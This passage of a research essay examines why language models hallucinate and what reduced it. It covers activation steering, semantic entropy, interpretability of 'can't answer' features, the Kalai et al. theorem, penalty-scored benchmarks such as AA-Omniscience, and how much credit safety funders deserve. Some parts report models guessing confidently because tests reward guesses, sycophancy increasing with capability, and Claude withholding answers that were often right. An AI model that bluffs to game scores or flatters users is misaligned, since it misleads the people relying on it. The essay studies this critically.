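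Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, went from reading activations to changing them. They worked with LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, in its 7-billion-parameter size:

1. They split TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question with a true or false answer, and recorded the output of each of the model's *attention heads*, components that pass information between words.
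2. They trained a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones. Most heads were little better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%.
3. They picked the 48 most accurate heads and, for each, found the direction that leads from the average false answer to the average true one.
4. While the model wrote, they pushed the output of those heads in that direction, at every word.

The combined score for truthful and informative answers doubled from 32.5% to 65.1% with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. With Vicuna, another such version, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, and truthfulness alone rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. Those figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness came from saying less. Applying the method more strongly made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, and beyond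 a certain point the combined score fell.

The gains were much smaller outside TruthfulQA. On two sets of ordinary factual questions, where LLaMA had to rank the right answer above a plausible wrong one, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% and from 89.6% to 91.1%. Putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt also worked better than the intervention when both used the same small share of TruthfulQA, with a combined score of 49.5% against 43.5%. Companies probably had little reason to adopt the intervention, since prompting is easier and doesn't make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

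Li and colleagues also steered LLaMA with the direction that Burns's method finds, which raised its score from 30.5% to 33.4%. A random direction raised it to 31.2%. Two grants from the US National Science Foundation supported their work at Harvard. They thanked several safety researchers for discussions but named no safety funder.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford took a different approach in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which *Nature* published in 2024. It needs no access to a model's activations. The software asks the same question about ten times, uses a language model to group the replies that mean the same thing, and calculates

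semantic entropy = − Σ p(c) × log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of replies in group c. If all the replies agree, the result is zero however differently they are worded. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would give about 1.1, the highest value possible with three replies.

The researchers measured how often a wrong answer received a higher entropy than a right one, where 50% is chance. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, the figure was 79%, compared with about 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true. This is a clear improvement, but like Tian's consistency check, the entropy method misses mistakes that a model makes every time, which probably include many of TruthfulQA's superstitions. Asking ten times also takes roughly ten times as much computing, a serious drawback for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The method also detects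 bad answers without supplying better ones.

Yarin Gal, who led the group, held a British government fellowship meant to support AI research in general rather than to reduce risks from AI. No major chatbot is known to use the method.

### Claude's default answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, gives the best evidence so far on what determines whether a commercial model answers a question. Anthropic's researchers built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku with parts that people can interpret, and traced how those parts influence each other. They found a group of "can't answer" features that is on by default when someone asks Claude a question. When the question mentions somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names switch that group off and Claude answers.

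The researchers then tested this explanation by interfering with the mechanism. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin (a made-up name) plays, Claude normally replied that it didn't know. When they activated the features for familiar names, it consistently claimed that Batkin played chess. The mechanism can also misfire without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he hadn't worked on. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default "I don't know" reply, though Claude couldn't supply a correct answer.

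This fits Fan and colleagues' later finding that models guess more about obscure items than about invented ones. It also suggests training models to check whether they can recall the answer, not just whether they recognize the name. But the evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and Anthropic estimated that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Anthropic didn't report using the finding to change how it trains Claude.

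A few months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, had identified similar features in Google's openly available Gemma models. These features respond to known and unknown names, and changing them could make the chat version refuse or hallucinate. They were already present in the base model, which suggests that chat training made use of an existing signal. Ferrando did the work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Open Philanthropy supports. In this case, safety-funded researchers found an important part of the explanation before the company did, and for far less money.

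### Who paid, and who used the results

| Work | Who paid | Known use by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (2021) | Oxford, at an institute with safety grants; OpenAI | Scores in reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta |
| Stating confidence in words (2022) | Oxford and OpenAI | None known |
| Models judging their own answers (2022) | Anthropic | None documented in a product |
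| Unsupervised truth probe (2022) | Partly Open Philanthropy | None known in a product |
| Inference-time intervention (2023) | US National Science Foundation | None known |
| Semantic entropy (2024) | Partly the British government | None known |
| Features for known names in Gemma (2024) | MATS, with safety funding | None known |
| "Can't answer" features in Claude (2025) | Anthropic | Explains Claude's behaviour; no documented change in training |

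The last column may understate what companies used, but secrecy probably isn't the only reason for the pattern. Several of these projects were meant for a future in which a capable system might mislead people on purpose. A probe that still works when a model lies is more elaborate than a company needs for catching ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong birthday.

### Safety researchers inside OpenAI

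WebGPT and InstructGPT contributed more directly to products, and people who cared about AI safety helped to build both. Jacob Hilton worked on TruthfulQA, advised on Evans's request for proposals and was one of the lead researchers on WebGPT. The WebGPT team tested the system on TruthfulQA, where about 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. They also distinguished imitative falsehoods from other hallucinations when analysing its errors. The InstructGPT researchers included Hilton, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work. Christiano, Leike and others had developed learning from human ratings in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

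The InstructGPT work counts as safety-motivated, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pay for it, because it made the company's product easier to use and customers preferred it. We therefore can't tell from the researchers' motives alone whether OpenAI would have funded the same work without a concern for safety.

The boundary between commercial and safety-funded work is also less clear than the source of the salaries suggests. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders joined OpenAI's board. The first experiments on learning from human ratings took place in the first year of that grant. WebGPT and InstructGPT came after it ended, when OpenAI relied mainly on investors, above all Microsoft. If the grant made the early experiments possible, safety philanthropy deserves some credit for the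 method that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. But the grant was for general support, OpenAI had other donors, and Google's DeepMind took part in the same experiments.

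## Why do commercial models still guess when they are unsure?

Commercial models still guess partly because most of the tests that companies advertise give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. This doesn't fully explain the differences between companies. By autumn 2026 Google had models that seldom guessed, while Anthropic's most accurate model still gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on about two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

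*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* as a revision of their 2025 preprint, argues that training a model to predict text makes it produce falsehoods even if the text contains none. According to the paper, later training could remove many of these falsehoods, but companies choose between versions of a model using scores that favour guessing.

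### Errors from error-free text

The first step is the bound described earlier, which uses the model as a judge of whether statements belong to the valid set V or the set of errors E, and in which δ measures miscalibration:

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake.

- The judge may approve an error. Errors fill half of the judge's test, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it, but the judge approves only statements that the model writes with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Doubling these mistakes therefore gives a number no larger than the model's own rate of writing approved errors.
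- The judge may reject a valid statement. Valid statements fill the other half of the test, as often as they occur in the training text, so doubling these mistakes gives the share of that text that consists of rejected statements. The model gives those statements the same total probability, to within δ. Valid statements can use up at most |V|/|E| of it, since there are |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so errors must make up the rest.

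Adding the two parts gives the bound. The term δ is small after ordinary pretraining because pretraining adjusts the model to predict the text better. If approved statements make up 40% of the training text but the model gives them a total probability of only 30%, raising all those probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates if it contains some. The bound is informative only if plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. On a yes-or-no question with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound drops to zero or below, so they prove a separate result for multiple choice. Later training can change δ, and a model that never errs must have a large δ, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product.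 Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a database of answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that the text mentions once

The judge does worst on facts that follow no pattern and that the training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these are with an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. The model has learned to give dates as often as the text does, so it makes up the missing birthdays, and with 365 dates to choose from it is nearly always wrong.

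The full result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term matters unless N is large. With s at 20% and δ at zero, 100 million examples give a bound of 18%, but one million give less than 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for a very large body of text.

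Training can't depend on the answer to a question that the text never answers, so the proofs published with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treat the right answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The judge then does no better on average than a coin toss. The proofs also describe a learner that comes close to the bound by memorising every fact it has seen, abstaining as often as the text does, and otherwise guessing at random.

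This result explains invented birthdays better than invented references. Country capitals appear so often that s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong, as expected. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other people's footnotes, yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, and if so, the theorem about one-off facts probably isn't the main explanation for ChatGPT's fake court cases.

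The theory also has difficulty with truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the first version, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a fact is whatever the training text might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it was true. The newer version starts from a set of errors, which can be actual falsehoods, but still assumes that none of them occur in the training text. It therefore does not formally account for the superstitions in TruthfulQA, which models learn because people write them down.

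### When a guess pays

Companies can correct much of this after pretraining, so the second step of the argument has to explain why they stop short. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, when p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies an answer. Even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than an honest admission of ignorance earns.

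Which of two models looks better also depends on the penalty. The table shows SimpleQA scores under three penalties for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the two small OpenAI models that differ mainly in how often they abstain.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if surer than | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
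| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The older model scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about 4% of what a right answer earns. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, a program that never answered would beat both models.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests of ability, including SWE-bench, in which models repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher than admitting uncertainty. SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, counts abstentions separately, but companies often advertise only the accuracy score, which also rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

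Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A test might tell the model that a wrong answer costs 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. The right penalty depends on the situation. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, and a model can't tell which penalty a silent examiner has in mind. They want this rule added to the tests that companies already advertise, because special hallucination tests rarely influence which model ranks first. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. The correct figure, which the *Nature* version uses, is 3.)

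### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a company's choices by asking whether each scoring rule would favour adopting a simple method of reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers the same question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the user gets "I don't know".

They ran it on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The paper gives the share of right answers and a score that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, so the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

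| No scoring rule stated | Right | Right, with the check | Wrong | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and about one-third of Claude's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four by 3 to 13 points, because the models sometimes answered correctly the first time and differently the second. A company that picked the version with the highest accuracy would therefore reject the check for all four models.

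The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The next table gives the scores with a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100.

| Score with a penalty of 1 | Rule not stated | Not stated, with the check | Rule stated | Stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

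For Grok and Claude, telling the model the rule that wrong answers lose points worked about as well as the check, which takes three calls to the model instead of one. Both models evidently had some ability to detect when they were guessing, but didn't use it until they were told the rule.

When the instructions didn't say how errors would be scored, Gemini abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude on about a third. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding answers that were often right. In a rerun of the two small models, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini without a stated rule, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so the newer model had seemed to know less only because it was reluctant to answer.

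The paper's main claim from the experiment is that open rubrics remove the conflict between accuracy and honesty, because with them the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from another procedure. A model has no reason to abstain when there is no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with having the model pick the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points. This shows that a company can adapt its method to a rule it knows, which is a fair argument for stating the rule, but it doesn't show that checking for errors doesn't reduce accuracy.

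With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the instructions included the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering, so incentives can't be the whole explanation for guessing. The models also overestimate how likely they are to be right, and a better scoring rule exposes this overconfidence but doesn't correct it.

### How much blame do the tests deserve?

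The argument comes mostly from OpenAI researchers and is convenient for the company in one respect, since they blame public tests for a habit that OpenAI could train out of its own models. However, they include OpenAI among the companies that publish results on such tests, and their proposal would make OpenAI's models look overconfident.

The weak point in this explanation is the link between how tests are scored and how models are trained. Kalai and colleagues assert that companies in effect optimise for test scores throughout development, but they didn't train any models, so their experiment can't show how much guessing the tests cause. OpenAI's experience with o3 makes the link plausible, because rewarding only right answers probably made that model bolder. A strong version of the claim is harder to defend, because OpenAI then taught gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain on half of the SimpleQA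 questions, even though this lowered its accuracy and the popular tests still gave no credit for abstaining.

There is also disagreement about how widely penalties should apply. Kalai and colleagues want them in SWE-bench and other tests of practical skill. When Artificial Analysis announced its own test, it argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail is still useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. This seems right where failure is visible, since a programmer can run the code and discard it if it breaks, while a reader may never discover that a date is wrong.

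Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so tests that don't state one are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties but still guess when it doesn't. They also divide replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", which leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1987" that users may often need.

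### A commercial test with a penalty

Artificial Analysis' test, AA-Omniscience, comes close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis ranks models for paying customers to compare, so the test also shows how the market responds to this kind of scoring. According to its 2025 paper, the questions cover 42 topics in fields that account for 44% of US wages, such as law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, so the test might favour OpenAI's models. The models answer without search, and their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, but the instructions don't mention the size of this one-point penalty.

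When the company launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The company regards this as a flaw in the test and has suggested lowering the penalty for wrong answers to 0.5.

By autumn 2026 the top scores were far higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The next table compares two models from the launch with two from the current ranking. The shares of wrong answers, Carbon's share of right answers and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

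| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of misses answered wrongly | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning (Nov 2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Nov 2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

The scores from the two dates aren't strictly comparable. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had also changed how it graded several tests, including this one, which raised scores slightly. Since the larger change lowered the newer models' scores, the improvement from about 5 to 54 is real and probably understated. The share of misses that were wrong answers should be easier to compare, because questions that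 nearly every model gets right hardly affect it.

Google and Anthropic moved in opposite directions on that measure. In November 2025 Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model in the test at the time, gave a wrong answer rather than declining on more than four-fifths of the questions it didn't get right. A year later the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, while the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was well above that of Claude 4.1 Opus. Argon's caution had a drawback, as its score was no higher than Fable's 46, which means it got at most 48% of the questions right.

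Which of the leading models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable knows more, and it scores higher than Carbon if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone looking for ideas to check later, but a pharmacist would do better with Carbon.

There is little sign that companies raised their scores by training on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower than scores on the private ones.

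### What the headline ranking rewards

Few buyers study individual tests, so a penalty for wrong answers influences them mainly through overall rankings. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index and dropped three older tests. One of the dropped tests, MMLU-Pro, was among the nine that gave no credit for abstaining.

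AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the current version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy counts for 10%, and the other 5% depends on how often a model avoids a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The index doesn't use the test's score that penalizes wrong answers. Judging by their descriptions, none of the other eight tests seems to give credit for saying "I don't know", so only 5% of the index seems to reward abstention directly.

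Even that twentieth gives developers some reason to discourage guessing. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, which contributes 8.4 points to its index. Replacing one of the wrong answers with "I don't know" would add about 0.16 points, while getting that question right would add about 0.15. For a model that guesses this much, admitting ignorance helps its ranking about as much as learning the fact, and presumably costs its maker much less. Carbon earns about 10.3 points from the same test, and its two-point lead over Fable comes entirely from abstaining.

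An index like this can't show whether companies have improved across its versions. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that score differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

### Do customers want a confident answer?

The main commercial objections to this are that consumers want confident answers, as Wei Xing argues, and that careful replies need more computing. If Xing is right about consumers, a company that followed Kalai's advice would lose users to a rival that kept guessing, whatever the rankings showed.

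The point about cost applies to some methods more than others. The check in the *Nature* experiment takes three calls per question, and the whole experiment cost $2,778.56, or roughly three cents for each question under each set of instructions. That would be expensive for a free chatbot but trivial for a law firm. A model that has learned to abstain doesn't need extra calls, and stating a scoring rule takes one sentence. In the AA-Omniscience results, models with higher scores generally cost more to run, but Claude 4.5 Haiku beat several much more expensive models, including GPT-5 with high reasoning.

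The point about taste is harder to assess, since none of these studies measured whether users leave a chatbot that admits ignorance. Search makes it less pressing, because a model that recognises its own uncertainty can look up the answer and give a sourced reply instead of "I don't know". For this reason, Artificial Analysis suggests that models with modest knowledge and low rates of guessing may suit work with search and other tools particularly well. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess altogether, as Kalai and colleagues note, because a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

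Businesses give clearer signs of valuing restraint. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, on a test that gives a piece of legal work a score of zero if it contains any material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Under that rule, a model is better off leaving out a doubtful claim that the task doesn't need. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a quarter of the weight in its index for finance and accounting, far more than in the general index. Both companies sell to professionals or advise them, so their choices are reasonable evidence of what such customers ask for, though less direct than sales figures.

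Customers don't seem to strongly dislike either abstention or guessing, since Google built Argon, which declines or only partly answers about half of these questions, and Anthropic did not keep the lead it held in 2025. Anthropic may also have judged that its customers would notice the total number of errors more than how often a model admits it doesn't know. Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer to about 22% of a harder set of questions, down from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. It improved by knowing more, although it guessed on a larger share of what it didn't know.

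## Would rates have fallen as far without academic and safety-funded work?

Rates would probably have fallen as far, though some of the improvement would have taken up to about a year longer. Companies were already working on most of the methods that reduced hallucination when outside researchers published their own versions. Outsiders contributed more through tests and criticism, and it's harder to say when companies would have produced those themselves.

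The comparison is with a world where, from 2017, universities published nothing on factual accuracy and nobody worked on truthful AI out of concern about its risks, but companies still had their investors, users and computers. The last column of the table estimates how much later each ingredient of today's chatbots would have reached customers in that world. "Documented" means that a company is known to have had the method already. "Judged" means that the estimate rests on circumstantial evidence and could easily be wrong.

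| Ingredient | Who published it first | Who paid | Were companies pursuing it then? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Google, then Facebook with two universities (2020), building on older question-answering research | Mainly the companies | Yes | None (documented) |
| Learning from human ratings | OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) | Google, and OpenAI with a $30 million safety grant | Yes, largely through staff worried about AI risk | About a year (judged) |
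| Claim-by-claim checking | Three research institutions and Meta (2023); similar scoring of summaries since 2004 | Mainly US public money and the Allen Institute | Partly | Six months to a year (judged) |
| Abstention training | Oxford and OpenAI (2022) for stating confidence; two universities (2023) for declining | Oxford and OpenAI for the 2022 work | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | A few months (judged) |
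| Penalty scoring | No clear first; school exams did it long before AI | OpenAI and Artificial Analysis for the recent tests | Yes | None (judged) |

The estimate for retrieval is the least likely to be wrong. Google had its own system before Facebook and its university partners published theirs, and both companies needed search for reasons other than reducing false answers. As Evans pointed out in his request for safety research, a model could not practically answer from memory what the weather in London is now.

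In 2020 OpenAI published a way to train a model on human ratings of its summaries of Reddit posts. Paul Christiano led the project because he was worried about the long-term risks of AI. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, thought it reasonably likely that without him, nobody would have published a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. Open Philanthropy funded this kind of research, so she may have been inclined to rate it highly, but she also expected companies to do much more of it in future.

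If that paper had come out a year later, progress on hallucination might not have been delayed by a year. InstructGPT invented less content because it was trained to imitate contractors' answers, and it scored better on TruthfulQA because it was also trained on human ratings. A ChatGPT trained only on the contractors' answers might have been just as faithful to a document but repeated popular misconceptions more often.

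Companies had some of what they needed for claim-by-claim checking. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4's factual accuracy on internal tests two months before FActScore came out, and DeepMind published its own checker, SAFE, the following year, though Axios notes that it built SAFE with researchers at Stanford and the University of Illinois. Abstention training would probably have been delayed less, because Anthropic was already studying in 2022 whether models know what they know. The idea of penalty scoring was available to everyone, but companies lacked a reason to adopt it.

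These delays would have overlapped, so they shouldn't be added together, but they would still have mattered to users. On OpenAI's sample of ordinary requests, the share of replies with a major error fell by nine percentage points between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. If the whole improvement had arrived a year late, about nine more replies in every hundred would have contained a major error during that year.

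### The case that markets were enough

Even people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone agree that companies would profit from fixing hallucinations. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a fix "would be quite lucrative" and that many people are working on one. It leaves open whether their effort will soon succeed or whether the problem, having lasted several years, is unusually hard to solve.

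Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who for years led AI research at Meta, predicts that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did. He accepts that mistakes along the way may hurt some people. His remarks, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, were about superhuman AI, but the history of hallucination fits them fairly well. Companies released flawed products, users found the flaws, and later versions had fewer of them. But cars and aeroplanes also became safer through government rules and public investigations of crashes, so the comparison overstates the role of markets.

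*Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that companies act when unsafe products cost them money through lawsuits, fines, nervous investors or staff who leave. Its example is cybersecurity, where expensive breaches created a large industry of firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It argues that AI safety will follow, and faster if government policy helps. So far, hallucination doesn't fit this account well, since false answers have cost AI companies very little in court and the prospect of sales to businesses probably mattered more.

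Recent results from Google and Anthropic support the case for commercial pressure. Anthropic has closer ties to safety donors than Google does, yet by autumn 2026 Google had the models that guessed least on AA-Omniscience. This is only one test, but it shows that a company can train its models to guess less without having been founded with safety in mind.

The main evidence on the other side is how long the improvement took. In September 2025 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* said the winning company would gain the most promising market of the modern era, and called it surprising that the industry had achieved only a moderate reduction in three years. OpenAI's explanation was that training and tests reward guessing. The article took the simplicity of this explanation as a sign that companies had spent too little on the problem because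 they were busy competing with each other. It appeared before the large gains of 2026, so it now looks too pessimistic about the outcome, though it may still be right about the delay.

The same article also attributes the slow progress to the difficulty of part of the problem. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car accident and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son because she is the boy's mother. In a version where the mother dies instead, the surgeon is simply the father, but some models answered that the surgeon must be the boy's other mother. They had seen the original many times and missed the change. A model that makes this kind of mistake doesn't detect that it is guessing, so rewarding it for admitting uncertainty won't help much.

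How much outside money mattered depends on whether companies neglected hallucination or found it hard to fix. If they neglected it, a small grant could start work that nobody else was doing, but if it was hard, the few million dollars that Open Philanthropy spent on truthfulness would have made little difference next to company budgets. Neglect was probably more common before ChatGPT, and difficulty more important after it.

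### What companies had less reason to supply

In 2021 chatbots had few customers to complain about their mistakes, but outside researchers were already working on the problem. TruthfulQA and Evans's request for proposals both date from that year. Cotra illustrated the problem with GPT-3, which she thought had learned enough about symptoms and remedies to give better medical advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Researchers were therefore trying to get models to use what they had learned before there was much commercial reason to, and when ChatGPT became popular OpenAI already had people who had worked on this for years. Their head start mattered less as companies spent more.

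Outsiders also supplied tests that any company could use, whereas no one else can repeat a company's private tests on its customers' conversations. But buyers would probably have had common tests by 2025 without any university's help. OpenAI released SimpleQA and Google released FACTS, even though a company gains little from publishing a test that its rivals might win, and firms such as Vectara and Artificial Analysis made a business of comparing models. There might have been fewer tests of long answers, which are harder to grade and less useful for advertising.

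Companies would have been least likely to replace outside researchers' criticism of their products. A company that sells legal research software has no reason to publish its product's hallucination rate, and the public learned those rates from researchers at Stanford. The HalluHard benchmark also came from outside the companies. It's easier to show that this criticism informed buyers than that it changed the products.

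*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives some idea of how little companies publish on these subjects. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products, a category that includes hallucinations, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and copyright. The universities' share was slightly higher, at 6%.

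Those figures probably understate the companies' work on hallucination. The study leaves out system cards, where OpenAI publishes most of its hallucination rates, and it found papers on these problems by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. It is therefore better evidence of the companies' open research than of their total effort. It is also evidence against giving universities much credit, since most of their papers were about other topics too.

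### Do truthful models just have more ability?

A model might score well on a test of truthfulness because someone made it more truthful, or because it is a better model overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes in *Safetywashing*. Most of them worked at or with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that aims to reduce risks from AI. The title is their word for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

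They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They combined each model's scores into one number,

   ability of model i = Σ wⱼ × zᵢⱼ

   where zᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test j. They chose the weights wⱼ so that the result captured as much of the difference between models as possible, which came to about 71%.
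3. They ranked the models by this number and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

For calibration, they compared the models' results with their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, instead of the combined number. In every row below, a positive figure means more capable models also did better on the safety measure.

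| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Brier score | Calibration and accuracy mixed together | 95.5% |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches how often the model is right | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA rankings correlated just as closely with the amount of computing used in training, at 83.1%, while the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. That comparison slightly exaggerates how closely TruthfulQA tracks ability, because a score combining 12 tests is less noisy than any one of them. Even so, the correlations strongly suggest that a company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without trying to make it more truthful.

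This result supports the commercial explanation, because customers pay for capable models and this kind of truthfulness seems to come with capability. It also weakens TruthfulQA's early finding that larger models were less truthful. By 2024, more capable models scored higher on the benchmark even before chat training, with a correlation of 69.7% between capability and score. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. They also warn that grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work. On this view, safety funders who paid for gains on TruthfulQA may have funded improvements that companies would have made anyway.

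The lower half of the table supports the other side. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, hardly improved as models became more capable. The chat training that turned them into products made it worse, raising calibration error by 11.5% on average. Sycophancy increased with capability. Neither problem was going away on its own, so deliberate work on them had more to add.

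The study explains less about the fall in hallucination after 2024. Its models range from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest openly available, and across such a range, scores on almost any test will correlate with size. OpenAI's GPT-5 models improved differently. They made far fewer errors but answered hardly any more questions correctly.

### What made this failure easier to fix

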